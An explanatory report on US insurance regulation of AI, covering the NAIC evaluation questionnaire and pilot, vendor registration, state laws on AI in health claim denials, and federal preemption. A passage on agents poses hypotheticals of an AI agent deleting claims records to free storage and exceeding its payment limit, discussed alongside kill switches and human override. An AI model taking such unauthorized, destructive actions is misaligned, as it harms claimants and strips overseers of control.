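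The insurer and the examiner could disagree about whether the summary tool has a direct consumer impact. Version 5.0 says that a system has one if its output can create final outcomes for consumers, including claim denials and settlements. The term has "less applicability" to internal tools that do not determine or materially affect what happens to a specific consumer. An incomplete summary can materially affect the driver's claim, but the definition begins with systems that augment or automate decisions, so the insurer has a good reason to leave the summary tool out.

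The second part of Exhibit A partly fixes this by letting the examiner request an inventory of models in the areas under review, with the purpose, risk level and consumer impact of each. The insurer would have to list the summary tool and describe its consumer impact in words, and the examiner might then ask more about it.

The treatment of risk is a bigger weakness. Version 5.0 uses the financial examination handbook's definition of materiality, which is the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. It defines inherent risk as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting" before any controls. These definitions suit a model that sets reserves but work poorly for wrong denials, which save the insurer money. In the earlier example, 2,000 wrong denials cost claimants $6 million, which may be far below a large company's materiality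 threshold.

The NAIC also removed the definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers" from version 5.0. The questionnaire did not use the term, but deleting the definition left the Supplement with financial measures but no measure of consumer harm.

**Exhibit B** covers the AIS Program, either through open questions or through a checklist that requires a document name and page number for each answer. For systems with a direct consumer impact, the insurer must say whether a person is involved, how it finds and resolves errors, whether it handles high volumes, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. It could skip these questions for the summary tool, but would still have to explain how it tests systems bought from vendors and assesses the autonomy and reversibility of its AI systems. The instructions state that these questions create no new requirements for an AIS Program.

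The checklist also covers how the insurer tracks complaints that result from AI. Miguel Romero of the NAIC said regulators had heard that consumers were increasingly using AI to write complaints, which can obscure the underlying problem and make the facts harder to verify, according to minutes from the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026).

**Exhibit C** contains 15 questions about each high-risk model. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk, so the summary tool appears in this exhibit only if the insurer rates it high-risk or the examiner asks for it. One question is whether the model automates, augments or supports decisions, so the drafters evidently thought a support tool could be high-risk.

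If the tool is included, the insurer must give the model's name and version, say whether it can modify the model, and describe the model's limitations. It must also describe how it tests for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination, and when it last did so. It must disclose any regulatory action over the model, to the extent the law permits. For a rented language model, the date and content of the last test are better evidence than the version number, because the version number may not change when the model does.

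**Exhibit D** lists 24 types of data, such as medical information, income, driving behavior and voice analysis, and leaves one more line for the regulator to fill in. The insurer describes how the model uses each type and where the data come from. But the instructions cover data used to train or test the model, and the insurer must leave a line blank if the data played no part in the model's development. The insurer did not develop the language model and probably can't find out what the vendor trained it on. The driver's medical notes, address and police report reach the model only when it processes her file. Read literally, the instructions would let the insurer return an almost empty form for a model that processes everything in the file. An examiner can avoid this by using the extra line to ask what data the model receives in use.

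### The pilot

The pilot states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida and Louisiana took part without having adopted the bulletin, and California and Colorado have their own rules. A state can use the Supplement without adopting the bulletin because its authority to ask questions does not come from the bulletin.

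Regulators started contacting companies in the spring, mostly insurers based in their own states, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026), a law firm's alert. The regulators met almost weekly to compare experiences. Some used the questionnaire in a market conduct or financial examination they had already planned, and others sent it separately. Each state could change or add questions, which makes answers harder to compare between states.

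NAIC (2026) noted in a plan for the pilot that states could take other regulatory action on AI while the pilot was running. The participating states could therefore still examine a company over its AI, and the plan did not make the pilot a safe harbor.

### What the trade groups objected to

Before the pilot started, trade groups complained in a joint letter of December 5, 2025 that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies and had no set duration, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Mondaq's legal guide *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat a pilot request as a chance to influence the rules, but also as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect later examinations. Given that risk, an insurer is unlikely to refuse a request from its home regulator, so the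 groups had a point about compulsion.

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) was more concerned with burden and confidentiality. In a letter of December 2, 2025, published in the NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), it asked for a streamlined tool. Its second letter, of July 21, 2026, drew on members' experience in the pilot of version 4.0. Some of its requests match changes in version 5.0, which appeared six weeks later.

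| ACLI's request in July | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Define "AI model" | Added |
| Take legal and compliance work and services to agents out of Exhibit A | Neither is on the list |
| Exclude GLMs and other transparent models | Included, in their own columns |
| Drop Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Kept, with one column removed |
| Let a company send the same answers to several states | Regulators "may accept" earlier answers that are still current |
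| State the confidentiality protections clearly | Each state's own law applies, and regulators should cite it |
| Separate market conduct questions from financial ones | One set of exhibits for both |

The dispute over GLMs is the most substantive. ACLI argued that these formulas are transparent and that regulators already review them. It also cited the European insurance regulator's conclusion that the risks of GLMs come mainly from governance and business practices rather than the type of model. But that conclusion is a reason to include GLMs in the Supplement, which is largely a questionnaire about governance. Many of the disputes over credit scores and proxies also concern such formulas.

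The drafters kept GLMs and added guidance that GLMs, like other machine learning models, can cause unfair discrimination. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described this stage as broadening the pilot. The separate columns give insurers some relief because a regulator who sees that a company uses only GLMs can decide not to send the other exhibits.

Insurers have more reason to worry about confidentiality when a state sends the questionnaire outside an examination, because the laws that protect examination papers may not cover an informal survey. The protection can also differ between states. Version 5.0 tells regulators to cite their authority for each request and the confidentiality laws that apply. This helps, but the questionnaire cannot add to the protection state law provides.

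### Was the Supplement adopted?

The regulators planned to collect comments on version 5.0 for 30 days in September, publish version 6.0 for another 14 days of comment in October, and consider adopting version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting in November. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) lists an hour-long session for the working group on November 16. It is not clear whether the group voted that day or what it decided.

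Adoption of the exhibits matters less than it would for a model law, because they are optional and regulators in the pilot used an earlier draft with real companies. Adoption would make the wording more uniform and probably persuade more states to use it, but an insurer that receives the questions in an examination has to answer them either way.

### What counts as evidence that controls work

An insurer can answer most of Exhibit B by attaching documents. Imsirovic's presentation to the NAIC working group on August 13 was about what should lie behind them. He said that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice, and he described what he would look for. (He was speaking for discussion only, and AM Best has not changed its rating criteria.)

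If monitoring detects drift in a predictive model's performance, the company should be able to show that it changed a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. Imsirovic described a dashboard that never leads to a change as weak evidence.

For generative AI, he would ask whether the company retests the system when the vendor updates the model, and whether it reviews more important outputs more strictly. The company should also know which prompts it uses, or it will have trouble explaining the output.

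A company needs the most concrete evidence when it uses agents. It should have tested the agent's permissions and kept logs that let it reconstruct what the agent did. It also needs a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state, and a person with authority to override the agent. The level of approval should depend on the action, with a higher level for issuing a payment than for looking up a policy.

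To assess human oversight, Imsirovic suggested asking for an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a good question for the driver's insurer, but one example proves little. The insurer could learn more by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the adjusters catch.

This kind of evidence seems to be rare. When Imsirovic asks about governance, the most common answer is that a human is in the loop, but he hears this mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation.

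He also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving how a company uses it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models performed 59% better on multistep cyberattack scenarios when given ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. An insurer could also change the risk of its system by giving the same model better tools, wider permissions or more attempts.

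The institute also reviewed more than 177,000 tools built for AI agents. Over 16 months, the share of usage from tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter to 65%. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

Exhibit C is poorly suited to this problem because it covers a model's name, version and limitations, but not its prompt, the documents it retrieves or the tools it can use. If the driver's insurer gave its summary tool permission to update claim files, the name and version in Exhibit C would stay the same. The insurer might think to mention the change when answering Exhibit B's question about autonomy and reversibility.

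Regulators at the meeting were already thinking about such failures. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada compared a chatbot that misinforms a customer, which an employee can correct, with an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage space. Mary Block of Vermont said insurers should plan for shutting down an AI system as they do for losing a key employee.

### Registering vendors

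Imsirovic was also concerned that many insurers depend on the same vendors, models and cloud providers. Each company sees only its own dependency, but one weakness could affect all of them at once. Examiners have the same limited view because they look at one insurer or group at a time. If a popular language model began to misread a common exclusion, examiners in several states might each find a few wrong denials at one insurer and treat them as that insurer's problem alone.

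The NAIC is drafting a framework under which vendors of data and models would register with regulators. The draft covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, so it would not reach the vendor of the driver's claims-summary tool. The working group received 11 comment letters, and Jason Lapham of Colorado summarized their main themes for the NAIC committee in August:

- Vendors would have to certify compliance that they cannot control.
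- The protection of vendors' filings is inadequate and could vary between states.
- Registration may be voluntary in name only if regulators restrict the use of unregistered products.
- The framework should define a "material change" to a model objectively.
- The framework would duplicate existing state filings and oversight.

The first objection is partly right. A vendor can describe what it trained a model on and how it tested it, but it does not control whether an insurer uses the model to recommend denials. A certificate limited to facts the vendor knows would be more useful, and the insurer could certify the rest.

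Defining a material change will be especially hard for language models. When a vendor refits a pricing model, the coefficients change and anyone can compare the old and new prices. An update to a language model might improve most answers and make a few worse, and nobody could tell which ones from the vendor's description. A workable definition might require the vendor to report any change to the model or its default settings, and any change beyond an agreed amount in the model's answers to a fixed set of cases. The second requirement would catch an update that the vendor considers minor.

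The drafters hoped to have a version ready for possible adoption at the fall meeting too. Lapham said in August that they would first consider revisions in response to the comments.

### Should there be a model law?

Regulators have also discussed replacing the bulletin's expectations with a statute. The working group considered an AI model law in the summer of 2025. On September 29 it discussed next steps and heard about a separate AI model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), according to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2025). Its 2026 meetings have mostly been about the Supplement.

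If NCOIL and the NAIC produced different models, states could end up with different laws, which model laws are meant to prevent. NCOIL's members can introduce its model as a bill in their own chambers, while the NAIC's members have to persuade a legislature to act.

A statute could make the AIS Program a legal duty with penalties and require insurers to tell claimants when AI helped decide their claims. It could also give departments direct authority over vendors, which a bulletin addressed to insurers cannot do. At present, an insurer that ignores the bulletin faces no consequence if nobody detects any mistakes.

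The strongest argument against a statute is that it would be slow to change. The 2023 bulletin did not define agentic AI. The drafters added a definition to the Supplement in August 2026, by which time they had produced five versions of it, at least three of them within the previous year. A model law takes years to draft and then has to pass in each state, so definitions fixed in 2026 could be out of date before half the states had enacted them.

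Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Joshua Hershman, made a similar complaint in July. According to podcast notes from Zinnia (2026), an insurance technology company, he explained how the NAIC's slow process for model acts and the ambiguous word "testing" leave insurers "frozen." On this view, uncertainty about the rules also does harm, because insurers put off useful projects.

A statute would not necessarily end the uncertainty. Colorado enacted its law in 2021 but still had no testing rules in June 2026. A short law that required an AIS Program, extended the commissioner's authority to vendors and left the technical details to rules would avoid some of the delay, but those rules would face the same arguments over methods and thresholds.

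### Connecticut's December 2026 proposal

Connecticut has since proposed requiring ongoing testing of AI used in underwriting and claims. Insurance Business reported on December 4, 2026, that the proposal would also require insurers to have mechanisms to stop unauthorized AI actions.

Both parts of the proposal would go beyond the NAIC's bulletin, which encourages testing without requiring it and has no specific provision on stopping an agent. The proposal's effect will depend partly on its legal form. Insurers will have to comply if the state adopts it as a regulation, whereas another bulletin would set out what the department expects, as the 2024 version did.

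The requirement to halt unauthorized actions fits the agents that Imsirovic described. Suppose the Connecticut driver's insurer lets an agent pay claims of up to $1,000, and the agent tries to send her $4,200. The insurer's software would have to block the payment before the money leaves. Stopping the agent afterward would prevent the next error but would not recover the payment. The insurer would therefore need limits that the agent cannot change, as well as a kill switch.

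If an agent has permission to deny claims and wrongly denies one, a mechanism that looks for unauthorized actions would not stop it. Only testing could reveal that kind of error, so the testing requirement matters more to claimants.

For that requirement, the state would have to settle the ambiguity that Hershman complained about. An insurer could test whether the model's answers are correct, whether its performance has drifted since launch, or whether it treats groups of customers differently. A model could pass the first two tests and fail the third. The state would also have to define "ongoing," since with annual testing, errors introduced by a vendor's update could go undetected for eleven months. Retesting on the schedule suggested earlier for paired audits would catch most of these errors sooner, if the rule also required a retest whenever the agent's permissions change.

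## When must a person make the decision?

More than a dozen states have passed laws on AI in health insurance coverage decisions, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Most of these laws require a licensed clinician to make or review denials based on medical necessity, and most allow insurers to approve requests automatically.

No equivalent law appears to be in force for car or home insurance, though a New Jersey bill would create one. Few of the health laws specify how much work the clinician has to do, so it is often unclear whether a clinician who accepts a model's suggestion has made a decision.

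### What California's law requires

California's Senate Bill 1120 took effect in January 2025. The year before, insurers denied about a quarter of the state's health claims. Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* (2025) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024).

Suppose the Connecticut driver lived in California and her surgeon asked her health plan to approve the shoulder operation. The plan's staff could approve the request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues," could deny or modify it on grounds of medical necessity. That person would have to review and consider the surgeon's recommendation and the driver's medical history and individual circumstances.

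Under the same law, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based in whole or in part on medical necessity. Any determination it makes must rest on the patient's own clinical information, not solely on group data. For example, a model could not recommend against surgery just because most patients with similar injuries recover with physiotherapy.

Another clause requires the plan to ensure the tool does not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. Taken literally, this would prohibit any tool whose mistakes a physician might accept, so regulators will probably read it more narrowly.

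California's law is stronger than news reports often suggest. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), for example, reported that the law prohibits denials based solely on AI. Under such a rule, an insurer could argue that a denial had two bases, a model's output and a physician's signature. California's text largely prevents this argument because it lists what the physician must consider.

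The law covers only medical necessity, so it does not stop software from refusing the operation because the policy excludes it or because the driver has used up a benefit. Automatic approvals are probably lawful, though the law is slightly unclear. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and approving an operation seems to involve one. But that sentence refers back to the clause on denials and modifications, and other staff may approve requests.

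If the plan denies the request, it must explain the clinical reasons in writing and give the surgeon the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for the decision. The surgeon can call to find out whether that person knows the case. The state can inspect the tool and fine the plan for each failure. A willful violation by a health care service plan is a crime, according to a digest from the California Legislature (2025).

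### How other states word the rule

Many states have copied federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. Under this guidance, AI may assist with a decision but must consider the patient's condition and the treating physician's recommendation (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The table covers laws in force by December 2026. The descriptions of the Arizona, Nebraska and Texas laws come from Pimplaskar, *Minnesota Moves to Ban AI Decision-Making in Health Insurance Authorizations*.

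| State | Date | Scope | How it differs from California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Passed 2025 | Denials of claims | Does not restrict AI directly, but the insurer's medical director must review a claim before a denial |
| Maryland (HB 820 and HB 1563) | Passed 2025; second law in force June 1, 2026 | Utilization review | Insurers report denials every quarter and whether they used AI; the commissioner can investigate sharp increases |
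| Nebraska | Passed 2025 | Denials | AI may not be the sole factor; insurers must disclose its use |
| Texas | Passed 2025 | Insurers' decisions | AI may not be the sole basis; the commissioner can audit its use |
| Washington (SB 5395) | June 11, 2026 | Prior authorization, including public employee plans | AI may not be the sole means to deny, delay or modify care; insurers disclose the reviewer's credentials and report the share of denials that AI aided |
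| Iowa (HF 2635) | July 1, 2026 | Prior authorization | AI may do the first review, but may not be the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade a request |
| Indiana (HB 1271) | July 1, 2026 | Downcoding, which means paying a claim as if the treatment were a cheaper one | AI may not be the sole basis without a professional's review of the medical record |
| Alabama (SB 63) | October 1, 2026 | Prior authorization | Insurers certify every year that they monitor the AI for accuracy and discrimination |

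According to a tracker from the law firm Holland & Knight, an Arkansas law prevents insurers from using AI alone to deny prior authorization, though it does not mention AI. Colorado, Georgia and Utah have passed laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law on downcoding takes effect a year later.

Minnesota's law, which Governor Tim Walz signed on May 27, 2026, may or may not be in force yet. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) lists it as effective on August 25, but Pimplaskar reported before the signing that it would start on January 1, 2027.

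Summaries of Minnesota's law differ on how strict it is. Syverson and Hudalla (2026), lawyers for the state senate, write in *Laws 2026, Chapter 124* that a review organization may not "exclusively" use AI to make an adverse determination. The Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz* (2026) describes a flat ban on issuing denials by AI. It adds that the reviewer must have a Minnesota license and practice in the same specialty as the treating provider or a closely related one. California requires the reviewer to be competent in the clinical issue but not to share the provider's specialty.

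California's rule applies before, during and after treatment, while the AI provisions in Washington and Iowa concern prior authorization. If an insurer in Washington or Iowa used a model to refuse payment for an operation already performed, the patient might have to rely on other laws.

### Connecticut's rules for its own employees

Connecticut was among the states that passed laws in 2025 limiting AI denials, according to Pluribus News. On September 16, 2026, Comptroller Sean Scanlon announced rules that went further for coverage the state itself arranges, governing insurers' use of AI in the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan. The two plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

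Golvala (2026) reported in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* that Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated health plans. This suggests that the 2025 law does not already impose them. The Connecticut driver would therefore benefit from the new rules only if she belonged to one of the two plans.

As a customer rather than a regulator, the state can make data a condition of the contract, including how often reviewers reject a model's suggestion, without waiting for a new statute. Results from 270,000 members would also give legislators evidence for deciding whether to extend the rules.

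### Car and home claims

New Jersey's bill A5494 would apply the same principle to property and auto insurance. It would bar insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a homeowner, auto or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). The bill had not become law as of that September 18 report, but it can remain under consideration through 2027 because New Jersey's legislature works in two-year sessions.

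The maximum fine of $5,000 per violation is five times the ordinary fine in the NAIC's model claims act. If New Jersey counted each claim as a violation and set no overall cap, an insurer could be fined $1 million for 200 automated denials.

If "deny" means refusing a claim outright, the bill would leave a large gap, because many disputes over car and home claims are about the amount. If a model set the driver's offer at $1,500 for $4,200 of damage, the claim would be underpaid but not denied. Several of the health laws address a similar problem by covering decisions to modify or downgrade care.

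The right decision-maker is also harder to name for a car claim. The health laws can require a licensed clinician because the question is medical. A dispute over hail damage or a policy exclusion has no equally obvious expert, and a rule that lets any employee make the final decision would add less protection.

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis and Maryland's Democratic-led government support limits on how health insurers use AI, according to *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (Tahir and Sausser, 2026). But neither RISE Health nor Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists Florida among the states that passed a law this year. Manatt Health also did not include Florida's legislature among the seven it found still in session in the summer, so supporters of any bill that had failed by then would have to introduce it again.

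Other health bills in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma were still pending in July, while those in New Hampshire and Louisiana had died, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

### Four cases that test the phrase

Suppose a model suggests denying the driver's operation and a physician signs the denial four seconds later. This looks unlawful in California. The physician has the right qualifications but cannot have considered the surgeon's recommendation or the driver's history and circumstances in four seconds.

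A law with "sole basis" wording is less clear. The insurer would argue that the physician's agreement was a second basis, and the patient would reply that agreeing without reading anything added nothing to the decision. Utah's law addresses this by requiring reviewers, from January 2027, to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A federal bill would similarly bar insurers from presuming that AI output is valid (Skeete, 2026, *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*).

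The problem of cursory human review is older than language models. The Minnesota Medical Association cites an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each request in Cigna's batch denials, a rate of 3,000 requests an hour for one physician.

If an adjuster denies a driver's car claim after reading only a language model's half-page summary of the 200-page file, New Jersey's bill would probably allow the denial because a person made the final decision. The better argument against the denial is the insurer's duty to conduct a reasonable investigation.

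Health reviewers could work the same way. A summary of a patient's records can leave things out without the reviewer noticing, though an insurer might argue that it is her medical history in shorter form. The summary should at least link each statement to its source, and the reviewer should open the pages that bear on the reason for the denial. The reviewer should also read the surgeon's request, since it is the document most likely to contradict the summary.

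**A model approves automatically and refers the rest.** Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests. The model approves 700 and refers 300 to physicians, who deny 120. Physicians made every denial, so this process satisfies the laws in the table as long as they do their job. Iowa expressly allows AI to carry out the first review.

But the physicians know that the model approved none of the requests in their queue, and they may treat that as a recommendation to deny. The plan could test this by giving the same requests to two groups of physicians and telling only one group that the model had referred them. If that group denied more, knowing about the referral would be influencing its decisions.

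**A model can delay a claim without denying it.** The laws of California, Washington and Iowa mention delay, but none of the summaries of Alabama's and Nebraska's laws do. Even where a law mentions delay, the term is hard to apply because any referral to a physician takes longer than an instant approval.

In California, a health plan normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. The deadline runs from when the plan receives the information it reasonably needs and has requested, so a plan whose model kept requesting more records from the surgeon could postpone the deadline without missing it. The plan may request only what is reasonably necessary, so a regulator who suspected this would have to examine the requests as well as the decision times.

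Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization shows that delay alone can be a serious problem. The trial began in six states in January 2026. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients called it "horrendous" and full of red tape. According to Manatt Health, the vendor in Washington State missed a 72-hour deadline. It is unclear from these complaints how common the delays were, and state laws do not govern the federal program.

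The driver's car insurer would have more freedom. If its model sent her claim to an investigator for three weeks, the insurer would not have made a final decision, so New Jersey's bill would not apply. She would depend on the insurer's general duty to decide claims within a reasonable time.

### What evidence would show that a review is real?

A signature shows who took responsibility for a denial. To find out whether that person reviewed the case, a regulator would need records of how reviewers work.

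| Evidence | Sign of a real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each file | Reviewers take longer over complicated files | Software may record time on a file that is open but unread |
| Share of the model's suggested denials that reviewers overturn | Reviewers overturn some, and more of the doubtful ones | A low share can mean a good model or passive reviewers |
| Access to the full file | Logs show that reviewers open the original records | Access makes no difference if nobody uses it |
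| Authority to disagree | Reviewers can overturn a suggestion without a manager's approval | Productivity targets may still punish reviewers who slow down |

The overturn rate is the most useful of these, but only if the insurer also tests how many errors the reviewers miss. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 denials and reviewers overturn 30. The insurer also plants 50 wrong suggestions among the files, and the reviewers catch 15, or 30%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the model made about 100 wrong suggestions (30 ÷ 0.3), and the insurer issued about 70 wrong denials.

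That estimate assumes all 30 overturned suggestions were wrong and the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones. The insurer would also have to remove the planted files before sending any letters. Even a rough estimate would be more informative than the overturn rate alone, since a regulator who saw only the 3% might conclude the model was nearly always right.

Current reporting rules don't collect this information. Washington's insurers must report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI aided. If an insurer reports 60%, its reviewers might have rejected half of the model's suggested denials or none of them. Maryland's reports include the type of service, and the commissioner can investigate a significant rise in denials, especially for emergency care. That could catch a new model that denies too much, but not one that repeats a denial rate that was already too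 high.

Regulators in some states could ask for better data without new laws. California's law makes AI tools open to inspection and requires health plans to review the tools' performance periodically. The state also checks compliance during its regular on-site surveys and could ask for reviewers' logs then.

### Do automatic approvals help patients?

Insurers argue that AI speeds up routine work and that people still make denials. Dan Endreson of the Minnesota Council of Health Plans, whose members are nonprofit insurers, told legislators that AI is a "promising technology" for administration, according to the Minnesota House (2026). Licensed providers already make adverse determinations at the council's member plans, as state law requires.

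The benefit to patients can be large. In the example of 1,000 requests, 700 patients would get an answer within minutes instead of waiting up to five business days, and physicians would have more time for the other 300. A law that required a person to approve every request would remove these benefits without protecting anyone from a wrongful denial.

The doctors who campaigned for Minnesota's law largely accept this point. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority Bill on AI and Prior Auth Already Moving* (2026) explains that the bill would still let insurers use AI to process claims and approve care. The association objects to software that denies or delays care.

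Critics doubt that insurers will use the tools mainly to approve requests. In a survey the association cites, 61% of physicians feared that AI was increasing denials, but the survey did not measure actual denials. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of work by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, describes coverage algorithms trained on data optimized for containing costs, which insurers protect from scrutiny as trade secrets. A model trained to contain costs could approve easy requests quickly and still refer too many of the others for human review.

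If software approves nearly every request for a certain treatment, the insurer could instead stop requiring prior authorization for it, which would be better for patients than fast approval. Since January 2026, Minnesota has barred insurers from requiring repeated authorization for the treatment of chronic conditions, or any authorization for nonmedication treatment of cancer.

Automatic review could instead lead insurers to require authorization for more treatments, because it makes each review cheaper. Patients as a group could then be worse off even if each approval were faster. This will be easier to check in Utah from 2027, when state law will require insurers to publish their authorization requirements and their approval and denial statistics.

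## How far do state rules reach?

A law like California's does not protect most workers who get health coverage through their job. Their employers pay the medical bills themselves, which puts the plans under federal benefits law instead of state insurance law. Medicare Advantage plans also follow mainly federal rules. States still regulate car and home insurance.

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding them, and state insurance law is harder to override than general AI law.

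### Employers that pay their own claims

An employer can buy health insurance for its staff or pay for their care from its own funds, which makes the plan self-funded (or self-insured). A self-funded employer usually hires an administrator, often an insurance company, to process the claims. An employee may have that company's name on her card and not know that her plan is self-funded.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal statute, overrides state laws that relate to private employers' benefit plans but makes an exception for state insurance laws, so a state can regulate a policy that an employer buys. ERISA also forbids states to treat a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the exception does not apply to those plans. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, concludes that ERISA would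 likely override state AI laws on claims review for self-funded plans.

According to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), 71% of workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. The share is 25% at firms with 10 to 199 workers and 85% at larger firms. Employer plans cover almost 157 million people under 65. If workers' families are divided in the same way as workers, about 110 million people are in self-funded plans.

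The 71% only approximates the share of covered workers whose plans fall outside state law. The survey includes state and local governments, whose plans ERISA does not cover. But 38% of covered workers at smaller firms have level-funded plans, which combine a small self-funded part with insurance that limits the employer's losses. The 25% cannot include all of these workers, so relying on it may overstate how many workers at small firms state law reaches.

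ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but federal regulators have not explained what that means when software does part of the review. Employers must also act in enrollees' interest and monitor their vendors, though KFF found that courts and regulators have rarely applied this duty to health plans. The Labor Department did sue one large administrator for denying claims in bulk without checking each one for medical necessity, and the company settled by funding compensation.

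Workers in self-funded plans can still appeal a denial to an independent reviewer, a right that the Affordable Care Act extended to everyone with private coverage. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues, but the pledge is voluntary.

### The Medicare Advantage rule on algorithms

Federal law overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, except on licensing and solvency. Federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar these plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm or software that does not account for the individual patient's circumstances. A healthcare professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

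Suppose a model predicts that patients with a broken hip need 17 days in a nursing home. The plan may use the prediction to plan care, but it may not stop paying on day 17 for a patient who still cannot stand.

The rule fits predictive models better than language models. A language model reads the patient's own chart, so a plan could argue that the software considered her circumstances even if it missed an important note. The professional's review is then the main protection, and it has the weaknesses described earlier. The rule also does not address bias. In 2024, federal regulators proposed rules on discrimination by AI in Medicare Advantage, but the Trump administration did not finalize them.

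States have more influence over Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes. Federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial in a Medicaid managed care plan. A state can add conditions to its contracts with these plans, such as disclosure of AI use.

### What the executive order told agencies to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It declares a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and gives agencies several instructions:

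- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Pam Bondi did so on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.
- **A list of state laws.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. It had published no list by July 16, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a law firm's presentation to state legislators.
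- **Money.** Commerce also had to restrict some broadband grants to states with such laws. The notice was due by March 11, but the department missed that deadline, as Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* reported.
- **Disclosure.** The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones. Proskauer found that it had missed the same deadline.
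- **Deceptive practices.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws. It proposed a statement in July.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers had to recommend a bill to Congress, and the administration published its recommendations in March.

The order cannot override state law by itself. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, preemption has to originate with Congress, and an agency can preempt state law only with power Congress has given it. The order can still put pressure on states through lawsuits and grants. In April the Justice Department joined x.AI's case against Colorado's general AI Act. But Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that by June the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state itself or withhold money.

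The FTC's proposal concerns systems that a company has designed to put an undisclosed objective ahead of the user's. A company could not excuse the resulting distortion by citing a state law, and a state law that required such distortion might be invalid, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Facts that a system invents by mistake would not count as deception unless the company misrepresented how often this happens. The proposal probably matters little for insurers, because the FTC Act applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it.

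States adopted 280 AI-related bills in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 227 in all of 2025, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026).

### What Congress has considered

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget law, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to use the annual defense bill to preempt state AI regulation also failed.

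In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep enforcing general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. The model acts on trade practices and claims would fit that description fairly well. Colorado's insurance algorithm law and the laws on AI in health coverage are less certain to fit, because they apply specifically to AI or algorithms. The executive order listed child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI as subjects to leave to the states, with others to be decided later. The law firm Willkie noted that insurance was not on the list.

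In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An insurer that uses a rented model on claims may not count as developing AI, so the draft might not affect most insurance rules. Key members of both parties criticized the draft.

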